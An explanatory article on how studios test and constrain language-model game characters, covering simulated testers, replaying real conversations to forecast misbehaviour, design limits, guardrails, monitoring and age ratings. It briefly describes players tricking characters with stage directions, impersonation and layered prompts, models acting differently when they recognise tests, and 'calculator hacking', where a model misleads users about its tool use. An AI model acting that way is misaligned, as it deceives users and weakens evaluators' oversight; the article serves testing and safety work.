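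The trolling agent's results are harder to score. In one run it twirled a hula hoop at Captain Dmitri, who guards a checkpoint, and demanded a detour to the Glittering Teapot, a place that doesn't exist. Dmitri let the party through but told them the Teapot was not in Timberfall. Weekend counts this as the game staying on course. A stricter designer might object that the player was supposed to outsmart the captain, and that twirling a hula hoop shouldn't have been enough to get past him.

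### Automated testers in ordinary games

The larger experiments test games without AI characters. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, which uses GPT-4o to test online role-playing games. Code first summarizes the state of the game, with the player's health as high, medium or low, and recommends about five sensible actions. The model picks one. After 20 actions without progress, the model receives a screenshot and a history of its actions, and has to propose a new plan or report a bug. Separate checks flag crashes and actions that take unusually long.

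The researchers ran TITAN on 20 tasks from two commercial games, using bugs that the developers already knew about. It completed 95% of the tasks, compared with 82% and 83% for two other automated methods and 100% for three professional testers who were new to these games. It also found four bugs that nobody had reported. In one task the player had to defeat six enemies, but the game sometimes moved on after five. The human testers followed the instructions, defeated all six and saw nothing wrong.

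The paper reports that TITAN detected 82% of the bugs and the human testers about 18%. Those percentages match 9 and 2 out of 11, which are the counts for only one of the two games. In the other game TITAN found six, and the paper gives the human total as three in one place and one in another. The human testers were also just three people working through assigned tasks, which makes them a poor substitute for a QA department. TITAN's advantage in breadth is more convincing. It reached about 73% of the distinct situations in the tasks, while the human testers reached 27% in one game and 41% in the other. But it also had a false alarm rate of 30%.

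*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) measured how many bugs such testers find, giving models 30 small games with 124 confirmed bugs and up to 500 actions in each game. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of the bugs when it had the design documents and source code, and 44 when it had to play without them, as an ordinary customer would. Newer models may do better. Longer play helped most with bugs that a tester can notice only by comparing events far apart in the game, such as a merchant making a promise and later forgetting it.

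Even 60 out of 124 probably overstates the share of bugs found, because the list includes only bugs that automated agents reported. The agents filed 378 reports, and three QA engineers confirmed 124 of them. The 254 rejected reports also give some idea of how much reading such testers create for people.

Two papers from 2026 use language models for a narrower job, the smoke test, which is a quick check that new content works at all. In both, the model breaks a quest into smaller goals and then into actions. The program records how each action changes the game's state and searches the resulting map for routes to the end. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 finished all ten runs of every representative task in three simple environments. But on a five-stage quest, the average run covered only 52% of the states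 and actions the researchers had listed as worth checking. On a much longer quest in Minecraft, GPT-5's success rate was 90% at stage six and zero at stage ten.

In *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to reach every ending of a quest. The table compares their tester, EndWeaver, with other methods in Minecraft. The genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and varies its best action sequences, and the trained agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

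| Method | Runs that finished the quest | Finished runs that reached the hardest ending | Game steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 32.1% | 0.0% | 431,456 |
| Genetic algorithm | 55.6% | 12.5% | 5,262,322 |
| Trained agent | 43.7% | 2.7% | 335,163 |
| Trained agent with goals from GPT-4o | 68.8% | 11.6% | 293,112 |
| EndWeaver with GPT-4o | 100.0% | 28.7% | 1,413 |

EndWeaver also finished every run in two other environments, and 81.2% of runs in a faster one that uses StarCraft II. The step count leaves out the cost of running the language model. The results also depend on which model does the testing. In a cooking game, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku finished every run but never reached the hardest ending. A studio that looked only at the 100% completion rate would not have known that part of the quest was untested.

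### Quests that finish when they shouldn't

A tester that counts completed quests will find the ones that players can't finish. Where Winds Meet had the opposite problem, because the game marked quests as complete when the player had only typed a stage direction saying that something had happened. A simulated player that used this trick would have reported a success.

A studio can look for such cases with a second check, for example by flagging every reward that has no matching delivery in the game's records. That would work for a moonstone but not for Zhao Dali, whose change of heart happens only in the chat.

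Unacceptable speech is harder to detect than a broken quest. Ordinary code can find a broken quest in the world state, but a slur or a spoiler appears only in the character's reply, so a person or an LLM judge, with the weaknesses already described, still has to grade the replies. It also requires a more realistic simulated player. How a tester completes a cooking quest makes little difference, but to be useful for testing speech, it has to talk somewhat like a real player, because what a character says depends on the player's wording and tone and on everything earlier in the conversation.

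### Do simulated players talk like people?

Most of the evidence comes from customer service, where researchers test AI agents with simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. The simulated customers were wordy and polite. They gave all the relevant information at the start, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and never got really annoyed. An AI merchant in a game, if tested this way, would seldom encounter players who type half a sentence, sulk or accuse it of cheating.

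Weekend similarly noticed that its agents wrote longer, more descriptive messages than its real players do. Over a long session, the agents also drifted from the style in their prompts, so that one prompted to play passively gradually became active. An agent prompted to troll may therefore stop trolling just when the conversation has become long enough to be interesting.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a studio couldn't correct its results by subtracting a fixed number of points. Changing the model that played the shopper also moved the success rate by up to nine points. The simulated shoppers were least like speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English,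 and they exposed different failures than real people did. A character tested only with simulated players might therefore work worse for some groups of real players without the studio knowing.

Using several models as players should help somewhat. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. The gap was large. Simulators did things that people rarely do and omitted things they often do. Combining two simulators that behaved differently matched real behaviour more closely than using either alone.

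It is harder to tell whether a set of simulated messages is varied enough. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), simulated users that a judge finds realistic can still have a less varied vocabulary than people. A thousand messages to the merchant may be far too alike even if each one looks like something a player would type.

The main objections to simulated players are that they share the blind spots of the models they test and that they are less inventive than a crowd of people. The evidence that they are less inventive is fairly good, at least outside games. Shared blind spots are plausible, but none of these experiments directly tested whether a model is especially bad at finding the weaknesses of a character that runs on the same model. The missed ending in the cooking game shows only that a tester's own limits can hide part of a game.

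TITAN, however, explored more than the human testers did, partly because a program will try both ways of using an item. But there were only three testers, and the studies above don't compare simulated players with thousands of people competing to get free swords from a merchant. For now, simulated players can find useful failures if someone confirms them, but a clean result is weak evidence that a character is ready.

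### Replaying real conversations

A tester can reuse what people have already said instead of imitating them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described how they did this for ChatGPT. As OpenAI explains it, the basic idea is to take a recent conversation, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write another.

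The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. The part that remains is the opening, which may contain many earlier turns.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each opening, in conditions as close to normal use as possible.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
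4. Write a fixed set of instructions with which a language model grades each kind of misbehaviour, and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Ordinary tests tend to use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so they can show that a model fails but not how often it will fail in use. Random openings also include dull requests, in the proportions found in real use. They look less like tests too, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of runs from each group of ordinary tests, 5.4% of real conversations, and a similar share of replayed ones.

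### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes, while the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Replaying got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 right (54%). Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where they had recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. Replaying's lead is much narrower when small changes are included, with 20 of 27 cases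 right against 16 for the usual tests.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 over 60 pairs, on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast can have a high correlation just by getting that order right. Comparing the forecast with the previous model's rate is a harder test. For GPT-5.4, replaying was closer than that rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. That is still a reason to use replaying, since a studio that is changing models mostly wants warning of large changes, but the studio can't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

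The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This behaviour was also the method's best discovery. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search in the third step would have revealed it before that release.

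Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the live system. The conversations had also changed, but with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A method can therefore be good at finding faults and still be badly wrong about how often players will encounter them.

### What a game studio could replay

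Suppose the merchant has been in a game for a year and his model is about to be retired. The studio needs a record of the model's whole input for each exchange, not only the player's message. It can then send the same inputs to the replacement model and count how often the new merchant mentions his brother or offers a free shield. To test a new persona prompt, the studio would keep the same model and change only the persona prompt in the recorded inputs.

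The studio should also replay the old merchant before trusting the result. If he gave away the secret in 40 out of 100,000 live exchanges but only 20 out of 100,000 replayed ones, something is missing from the replay, and the forecast for the new merchant will probably be too low. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to find its errors.

A studio can often run the replay from a saved game, so that the game's real code returns the result when the merchant checks the player's inventory. Replaying an assistant's work is harder, because when the assistant looks something up or edits a file, the replay has to supply a believable result without touching live systems. In a trial on coding work, OpenAI used another language model to produce these results, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier results. A model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one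 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance.

Long conversations are a bigger problem, because a replay tests only one reply and the old character wrote all the earlier ones. If the old merchant never promised discounts, no opening will show whether the new one honors the discounts he promises. OpenAI saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early trials, but those conversations were with an assistant rather than a game character. In the film stories, narrators whose single replies were mostly acceptable usually contradicted themselves within 20 turns. A studio could have a simulated player continue from each real opening, so that the conversation at least starts with a person's words.

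Some studios will have no player conversations to replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who had given permission, with identifying details removed. Epic has only the conversations that players report, which are more like OpenAI's older tests than like a random sample.

### Openings for a game that nobody has played

A new game has no past conversations, so the studio has to find conversation openings elsewhere. Williams and colleagues tried the easiest source to get, public chat data, using WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to publish. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

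A game would probably do worse than that, since the WildChat conversations at least come from people using the same product. Hardly anyone in them is haggling over a sword, and none of them includes an inventory or a quest. WildChat couldn't help a studio check whether a character believes in a moonstone, but it could help check how he responds to insults, sexual requests or talk of self-harm.

Conversations from the studio's earlier game would be closer to what real players will type, because they come from people who were playing. They also include tricks that had time to spread, such as writing stage directions and posing as administrators. But they don't fit the new world, because the players were talking to other characters about other quests. A language model could adapt the openings, replacing a lost amulet with a moonstone, but the more it rewrites, the more the messages will read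 like those of a simulated player.

The best source of conversations to replay is a closed beta, in which a limited number of invited people play before release, because it has the right character, quests and world state. A thousand players having 50 exchanges a day each for two weeks would produce 700,000 exchanges, about as many replies as OpenAI sampled to check its GPT-5.4 forecasts. Conversations from later days are probably more useful than those from the first days, when players are still introducing themselves. OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's release than from one model to the next, and concluded that the most recent conversations may be the best ones to replay.

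But 700,000 exchanges from 1,000 people contain only 1,000 people's ideas. The players who accept an invitation may be keener and better behaved than the public, and in two weeks few of them will reach the late quests. Suppose one player in 5,000 would think of a certain trick without help. The chance that nobody in the beta thinks of it is

(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82

Among a million players after release, about 200 would think of the trick, and any of them could post it online. Having the same 1,000 people test for another two weeks would double the number of exchanges but might add few new ideas. Inviting 10,000 people instead would lower the chance of missing the trick from 82% to about 14%.

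## How much can design reduce what has to be tested?

A studio can limit what players' tricks achieve even if it can't foresee them all. If the model that writes the merchant's lines can't transfer a sword to the player, no message can get the player a free one, so testers don't have to search for such a message.

How much design can reduce testing depends on what the model decides while the game runs. The table orders five designs from the least freedom for the model to the most. Games often mix them, and a studio can add guardrails to any design in which the model writes lines during play.

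| Design | What the model does during play | What testers can check completely | What the player loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines generated before release | Nothing | Every line and every branch | Answers to anything the tree leaves out |
| Interpreter with fixed actions | Matches the player's words to an allowed action | What each action does at each stage of a quest | New replies, and solutions outside the list |
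| Free speech, rewards from world state | Writes the character's lines | When rewards and quest progress occur | Rewards for persuasion that the game can't record |
| Free speech behind guardrails | Writes lines, some of which a filter blocks | Fixed rules, such as a list of banned words | Some harmless replies, and some speed |
| Full control of speech and action | Writes lines and decides what happens | Whether the game carries out each command properly | Firm rules |

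Suppose an innkeeper has the key to his cellar and should hand it over only after the player clears the rats out of his barn. A studio could build him in any of these ways.

### Lines generated before release

A studio can use a language model to write dialogue and then leave the model out of the game. *Ontologically Faithful Generation of Non-Player Character Dialogues* (2022) defines the writing task. The developer supplies background facts, a list of speakers and statements about the quest. These statements cover the player's objectives at the start of the conversation, what should happen in it, and any new objectives at the end. The model turns all of this into a dialogue tree, which can loop back on itself and end in several places.

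Ordinary testing methods work on the resulting dialogue tree. An editor can read every line, and a program can check every branch for one where the player gets the key while the rats are still alive. Testers can also use the developer's statements as a checklist and look in the tree for each fact the innkeeper was supposed to mention. Translators and rating boards get finished text.

The tree can play differently for different players. In a system that Mian and colleagues call BPST, a language model writes each line in several emotional tones before release, and a small algorithm called a pursuit learning automaton picks among them during play. Jahangiri and Rahmani designed the system to avoid running a language model during the game (*Balancing Game Satisfaction and Resource Efficiency*, 2024), and choosing a line takes under a second.

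A standard pursuit learning automaton keeps a probability for each option and an estimate of how often it has received good feedback. After each piece of feedback, the automaton shifts a little probability from the other options to the one with the best estimate. If four tones start at 25% each and the step is 10%, the tone with the best estimate rises to 32.5% and the others fall to 22.5%.

Suppose the innkeeper speaks five lines in a row, each written in four tones. There are 1,024 ways to play the sequence, but an editor only has to read 20 lines and check the 64 possible pairs of neighbouring lines for places where the innkeeper is furious in one and tender in the next. The algorithm could still settle on a tone that suits the player's feedback but not the story. Testers can look for this by running the algorithm thousands of times with invented feedback, as they would test a treasure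 chest.

Jahangiri and Rahmani report initial findings that the system increased players' engagement and satisfaction. The system can vary the innkeeper's wording, but a player who asks him about a subject outside the dialogue tree will get nothing useful. Players seem to value the freedom to ask about other subjects, since open conversation kept them talking longest in the pilot study reported in *Open-Ended NPC Dialogue Favors Casual Players*.

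### A model that only interprets the player

A game can also let the player type freely but limit the character to a fixed set of responses. The model reads the message and picks one action from a list of allowed actions (a whitelist), and ordinary code carries out that action.

For the innkeeper, the list might have six items: the player greets him, asks about the barn, asks for the key, reports that the rats are dead, threatens him, or says something else. The quest has four stages: not yet accepted, accepted, barn cleared, and key received. That makes 24 cases, and a writer can supply a line for each. A tester can run all 24 through the code without using the model. The innkeeper should hand over the key in only two of them, when the barn is clear and the player either asks for the key or reports that the rats are dead.

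The model's choice of label still needs testing, but it is now much easier to grade. Nearly every test message has one correct label, so a program can count the mistakes. If the model misreads 3% of messages, a player who sends ten messages has a 26% chance of getting at least one odd reply. But no misreading can release the key early, because the code still checks the barn even if the model takes "I wouldn't touch your key" for a request.

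A studio can enforce the whitelist with constrained decoding. Before picking each token, the program sets the probability of any token that would lead outside the list to zero. This guarantees that the action is allowed, but the model can still choose the wrong one. Only two of the 42 papers in the review by Mian and colleagues used constrained decoding.

The drawback for players is that the innkeeper has only 24 things to say, and they can't bribe him or steal the key unless somebody put those actions on the list. Bicking, a programmer, tried to give players more freedom in a text adventure called Intra. Ordinary code keeps track of the rooms, the characters and which exits are locked, and the model can change these only by including particular tags in its output.

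The model first rewrites whatever the player types as either speech or an attempted action. If the player types that two characters, Marta and Ama, get into a disagreement, the game records only that the player attempts to provoke one. This step would probably have weakened the stage-direction trick in Where Winds Meet, because the model would have rewritten "your brothers appear" as an attempt to summon them.

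A second prompt then has the model resolve the attempt by answering seven questions in order, including whether the action is possible, how hard it is, and whether success calls for a tag. In the first room, the prompt includes a tag that unlocks the door, with an instruction to use it for any attempt involving the lock or a computer pad. The tag limits what the model can change, but the model still judges whether the player has earned the change. That judgement hardly matters for a door that almost any attempt is supposed to open. For the innkeeper's key, the condition is already in the game's records, so a studio has no reason to leave the judgement to a model.

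Intra also gives the model a random dice roll but lets it ignore the roll for the sake of the plot, so a tester can't work out how often a hard action should succeed. If code compared the roll with a fixed threshold for each difficulty level, testers could check the success rates directly. Only the model's difficulty ratings would then need human judgment.

### Free speech, with the key under the game's control

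In a freer version, the model writes everything the innkeeper says and can request a handover by adding a value such as "give key" to its reply. The code gives the player the key only if the barn is clear and the innkeeper still has it. These two yes-or-no conditions make four combinations, and the player should get the key in only one. If a player still gets it early, the cause is an ordinary programming error that a developer can reproduce and fix.

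Like the gatekeeper in the tournament example, the innkeeper may still say "Here you are" and hand over nothing. The code can make this less likely by checking the conditions before the model writes the line and stating in the prompt whether the innkeeper hands over the key. This won't always work, because the narrators in Ma and colleagues' film stories often contradicted facts in their prompts, although an innkeeper with only one barn to keep track of should do better. For the handover itself, the studio can avoid the problem by playing a pre-written line.

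Code can also protect secrets by controlling what the model receives. In Intra, a character's prompt leaves out events that happened in other rooms. The review by Mian and colleagues describes GROMIT, a system that generates program code during play and lets designers choose which parts of a scene the model can access. The merchant in the earlier sections can't reveal that his brother stole the moonstone, except by coincidence, if the code withholds this fact from his prompt until the player reaches the right point in the story. But he also can't hint at the secret by looking nervous when the player mentions his family, and a writer may want that hint.

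Quests that depend on persuasion fit this design badly. If the innkeeper is supposed to hand over the cellar key once he trusts the player, there is nothing in the game world, like the barn, for the code to check. A designer could have the code keep a trust score, require ten points for the key, and award points for recorded deeds such as paying a debt or finding a lost dog. The model could add up to three points for good conversation. Talking would then shorten the quest, but the player could not get the key by talking alone. This may disappoint players who enjoy talking their way past characters.

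### Free speech behind guardrails

Guardrails work on the text instead of the game's records. An input filter checks the player's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the player hears it. If either finds something unacceptable, the game can substitute a pre-written line. Testers can confirm that every word on a banned list triggers the substitute. But many filters are also trained models with uneven abilities, so testers can't check them completely.

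Two of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed describe games with guardrails. One game teaches children about safety, and the other, *Killer on Board*, is a mystery game. Another paper describes using a moderation filter. According to the review, nobody had tested the children's game against players who try to break it. The review does not report how many bad replies the guardrails missed or how many good ones they blocked.

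A studio needs to know both what share of slurs an output filter catches and what share of good replies it wrongly blocks. Suppose a game's characters produce 50 million replies a day, of which 500 contain a slur, and the filter catches 95% of the slurs but blocks one good reply in 1,000. Players would hear 25 slurs a day instead of 500. The filter would also block about 50,000 harmless replies a day, so fewer than one blocked reply in 100 would contain a slur. A player who has 50 exchanges a day would have a good reply blocked about once every 20 days, which most players would probably tolerate. A stricter setting that catches 99% of slurs but blocks one good reply in 100 would let only five slurs through each day, but it would interrupt the same player about every other day.

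A second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If it catches 95% of the 25 slurs a day that the first filter misses, about one a day gets through. If the two filters have similar weaknesses and the second misses 60% of those slurs, 15 a day get through.

Output filters also add delay. If a filter must check the whole reply before the character speaks, the game cannot hide part of the wait by presenting the first words early. Checking one sentence at a time is faster but may miss an insult that only becomes clear in the next sentence.

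None of this protects the key. "Here you are, friend" is equally inoffensive whether the rats are alive or dead.

### Full control of speech and action

When the model has full control, the game carries out any action the model outputs. If the model outputs "give key", the player gets the key. The rule about the rats appears only in the persona prompt, so the game doesn't enforce it.

Testing that sentence takes far more work than testing four combinations in code. Even if 10,000 test exchanges produced no early handover of the key, a later exchange still could, and players who want the key will look for messages that the testers didn't try.

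The player gains the chance to solve the problem in a way nobody planned. Someone might tame the rats, buy the barn, or convince the innkeeper that the animals belonged to his late grandmother and deserve respect. Bicking wanted Intra to let players find valid solutions that no other player had found.

But Bicking also gives a good reason not to let the model control some facts. When a game has only a story and no recorded facts, players can win by steering the plot until success seems like the natural next event. Getting a key from an innkeeper may take little steering, since the model was probably trained on many stories in which the hero gets the key. A studio could compromise by letting the model decide small things, such as whether the innkeeper offers free soup, and using code to decide whether the player gets the key.

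### AI teammates in two shooters

PUBG Ally combines several of these designs. It speaks freely, but a behaviour tree controls its actions and the game engine supplies its facts. According to NVIDIA, KRAFTON also gave a larger model a detailed specification of the map, the items and Ally's abilities, then trained the small model on example responses that the larger one generated within that specification. The small model therefore learns the rules in training instead of needing them in a long set of instructions, but changing the rules may require new training and another round of tests.

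Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that KRAFTON rented whole internet cafés and recruited more than 1,000 players, who played about 40,000 matches with development versions of the AI teammate. KRAFTON kept replacing the version they played with, so no single version went through all 40,000 matches.

The team scored how good a teammate each version was using a weighted sum of dialogue and action measurements. Testers ranked the versions quite differently from what the score predicted, and the team adjusted the weights to match what players valued. A closed world makes it easier to check things with a definite answer, such as whether Ally reports the right number of bullets. KRAFTON still needed many people to judge whether Ally was good company, because that has no definite answer.

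The public beta still had faults. AllThings.How's *PUBG Ally Duo* describes Ella, the Ally character, marking an enemy more than 200 metres away through trees and then insisting that no enemies were in sight when some were clearly visible. She also said a supply crate was gone when it was still there, and stood by without firing when an enemy attacked at point-blank range. One guide can't show how common such faults were, and the Inven Global report gives no error rate either.

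The design should at least make false statements easier to trace. The engine may have returned the wrong information about the crate, the model may not have requested it, or the model may have received the right information and generated a statement that didn't match. Each fault needs a different repair, and a log of the model's requests and the engine's responses would show which one occurred. The failure to shoot is more likely a fault in the behaviour tree, which handles immediate combat, though the guide doesn't establish the cause.

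Players could also notice the restrictions. Ella refused to talk about anything outside the match and kept describing herself as a walking PUBG encyclopedia, which the same guide described as flat compared with a real squad. Limiting her to a narrow range of subjects makes the kind of remark that embarrassed Epic less likely, but it also removes much of the reason to talk to her. tbreak's *PUBG’s New AI Teammate Is Live* adds that her knowledge stopped before Update 41.1, so she might not understand newer items such as the Hybrid Scope. The mode also disabled voice chat with other players, which kept several people from influencing one character but left players with only Ella to talk to.

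Qualcomm's MindSand Behavior Engine divides the work in a similar way for a whole squad. The developers have used it for AI teammates in Starship Troopers: Extermination, a cooperative shooter. AI and Games Conference's *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026) explains that a language model turns the player's spoken command into a coordinated plan, with lines to speak and actions to perform, and the game's existing systems handle movement. Testers can check separately that a soldier reaches the right wall or guards the right door. They also have to judge the orders together, because four valid orders can still leave a door unguarded. The conference's description of the November 2026 talk includes no success rates or results from players.

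### What the constraints leave exposed

Ordinary code can enforce rules only about things the game records. It can check whether a player has a key, whether a rat is dead or how many bullets are in a magazine, but not whether a joke is cruel. When Darth Vader told a player that their performance suggested they were adopted, nothing in the match changed, so a check on the game's state would not have stopped him. Similarly, code can keep an innkeeper from giving away a key too early, but the innkeeper may still mock a player's accent.

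Design only partly protects truthfulness. Suppose a character says the north road is safe when the game has filled it with wolves. The game has a record of the wolves, but a program must first recognise that the sentence makes a claim about the road and then find the right record. That usually takes another language model, which may miss the claim. If the character says the old king was kind, but the writers never decided what the king was like, there is no record to check, and the next character may say the opposite. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) notes that players in earlier studies found such characters engaging and surprising but quickly noticed contradictions, and that researchers know little about when players forgive them.

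Structure can't give a character a personality either. In *Killer on Board*, the author sets each character's relationships and schedule from a fixed template, a behaviour tree controls state changes, and a language model with 3 billion parameters handles the dialogue. Mian and colleagues report that the game's developers found the model wasn't good enough to give the characters distinct personalities. A larger model might do better, but it would probably respond more slowly.

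An editor can check every line generated before release and reject cruel or dull jokes before players hear them. If the model writes lines during play, the studio can only test a sample. Having code control the innkeeper's key replaces thousands of test conversations about the key with four test cases, but the studio still needs thousands of conversations to find out how often he insults people.

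## What does this change about releasing a game?

Studios have always released games with known bugs, after ranking them by severity and choosing which could wait. When a programmer fixes a bug in a script, it comes off the list. But the entry for an AI innkeeper would be a measured rate, such as "insults the player about once in 5,000 replies". The studio can lower that rate, but it can't be certain that any repair will bring it to zero, so it has to decide what rate it will accept before releasing the character.

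### A limit for each kind of fault

A slur does much more harm than a dull joke, so the two need different limits. This table uses invented limits for a game with 50 million exchanges a day. The third column applies the rule of three.

| Fault | Most the studio will accept in a day | Clean test exchanges needed to support that limit | Response if the live figure is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur, or sexual talk with a child | 1 | 150 million | Turn the character off |
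| Unearned reward | 500 | 300,000 | Stop the rewards but keep the conversation |
| Major spoiler | 5,000 | 30,000 | Remove the secret from the prompt |
| Remark that doesn't suit the character | 500,000 | 300 | Revise the persona prompt in the next update |

One tester could run the last row's 300 exchanges in a morning. Few studios could run and reliably grade the 150 million in the first row, so most would release the character without showing that he meets the limit. The limit on slurs is therefore mainly useful for deciding when to act after release.

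Public accounts of how studios set such limits give little detail. Mitchell (2026), in *The Importance of QA for Strong AI Guardrails in Games*, describes how testers write layered prompts to manipulate a character into saying what its guardrails forbid, but gives no failure rates or release thresholds. The article mainly argues that only people can judge whether a line is culturally offensive. Mitchell directs QA at Side, which sells human testing to game studios and so has a commercial interest in this claim, although the weaknesses of LLM judges give the claim some support.

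Human testing alone can't verify the rates in the upper rows. At 30 seconds an exchange, ten testers working eight hours a day would need more than ten days to complete 100,000 exchanges, a third of the number needed to check the limit on unearned rewards. Mitchell's testers are also trying to break the character, so their results would not show how often he fails with ordinary players.

### Watching the character after release

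Releasing a character gradually can limit the damage from problems the studio missed in testing. Epic Games let creators build talking characters from 16 April 2026 but did not let them publish those characters until 30 July. When publishing opened, Epic also locked the voices and personas of some of its own characters, including Peely and Midas, according to its *Fortnite Ecosystem v41.30*.

The studio can also release the innkeeper to a small share of players first. If 1% of players get him, they will have about 500,000 exchanges with him in a day. A day without a slur would suggest that he would produce at most 300 a day with all players, and a day without one among 10% of players would lower that limit to 30. This works only if the studio would notice the slurs.

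Different faults need different kinds of monitoring. Ordinary code can log every reward and check it against the quest record. For common faults in speech, a program can grade a random sample. If it grades one reply in 1,000, the sample will have 50,000 replies a day, including about 50 bad ones if the fault occurs once in 1,000 replies, but only about one every two days if it occurs once in 100,000. A studio that doesn't want to store children's conversations could grade replies as the model generates them and keep only the totals, but it would have no examples to investigate.

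The studio depends more on players to report rare and offensive replies. Google's *AI-Generated Content*, a policy for its Play store, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

The studio also has to decide how many reports are too many. Suppose it receives an average of five reports of slurs a day, each arriving independently. An alarm set at 12 reports a day would go off by chance about once every six months. If the true rate tripled, the alarm would have about an 82% chance of going off on the first day. But one widely shared clip can produce hundreds of reports of a single reply, so somebody has to read the reports before concluding that the character has become worse.

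Creators on Epic's platform have a new page of charts on how players use their AI characters, but the charts will show a player who spends an hour tricking a merchant out of his stock as highly engaged.

The studio needs a way to turn the character off when something goes wrong. *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, 2026), which three lawyers at the firm Reed Smith wrote for game publishers, includes a kill switch among its recommended precautions. A switch can work at once, while a new prompt or filter needs testing first. If a trick shared among players produces ten slurs a minute, players will hear 300 if it works for half an hour and 1,800 if it works for three hours.

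The switch is useful only if the game still works without the character. The chatbots in Where Winds Meet are optional, so Everstone could presumably turn them off without much effect on the plot. If the innkeeper holds the only key to the cellar, the studio needs a scripted version of him ready. It also needs someone on call at all hours who has the authority to use the switch and can tell whether a reported phrase is a slur in the player's language.

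### What the stores ask

Valve runs Steam, the largest store for PC games, and asks developers who want to sell a game there to complete a survey about AI. The *Content Survey* distinguishes material that developers made with AI before release from material that AI generates while the game is running. Valve reviews the first kind like any other content. For the second, the developer must also describe the guardrails that stop the AI from generating illegal content.

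PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that Valve reworded the form in January 2026 to clarify that it isn't about tools that only make development more efficient. Developers still had to describe their guardrails.

Valve's question is about illegal content, so it usually doesn't cover a merchant who gives away his stock or an innkeeper who mocks someone's accent. Valve also asks developers what their guardrails are, but not how often those guardrails fail. It does compare the answers with the game, but its reviewers face the same problem as the studio's testers and have less time.

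Valve will not release games in which AI generates adults-only sexual content during play, whatever guardrails the developer adds, because it considers the legal risks and the risks to customers too great. It accepts such content in other games, where its staff can examine what the developer has made.

Google Play requires developers to ensure that their AI apps don't generate offensive content. Google's examples include apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature, but the policy isn't limited to these. It's unclear whether it covers a game in which the only AI character is a shopkeeper.

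### How to rate a line that nobody has written

Age ratings fit these characters even less well. For a boxed game in North America, ESRB's *Ratings Process* calls for a questionnaire and a video that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video. After release, testers may play the game to check that the publisher disclosed everything, and a publisher that didn't can face a fine of up to $1 million.

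The publisher of a scripted game can find the cruellest line in the files and film it, but nobody can film an AI character's worst reply in advance, because it may not occur until millions of people have talked to the character. If the character uses a slur once in 100,000 replies, a video of 200 exchanges has about a 0.2% chance of including one. If asked whether the game contains strong language, the publisher could only answer accurately with a probability, which it may not know.

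*Reshaping the Game*, Belitz and Hembt's guide to European law, makes the same point about PEGI and its German counterpart, the USK. Both assume that reviewers can see all the relevant content before release. Random content has rarely broken this assumption because it stays within limits the designers set, so a tractor simulator will not suddenly produce zombies. The two lawyers suggest confining the AI to approved material that raters can assess. This would work for an innkeeper with 24 written lines but would remove most of the reason for using a model that speaks freely.

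Games sold only as downloads usually go through the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). The developer answers a questionnaire, and IARC automatically assigns a rating for each region. The rating authorities can check the game later and correct the rating. This suits a character that changes after release, but the authorities still have to find out what the character says.

Rating boards already have a way to deal with unpredictable speech from other players. The ESRB adds a notice such as "Users Interact", which under ESRB guidance doesn't affect the age rating. A board could treat AI characters similarly, but the comparison is imperfect because other players choose their own words, whereas the studio chose the character's model, wrote its persona and put it in the game.

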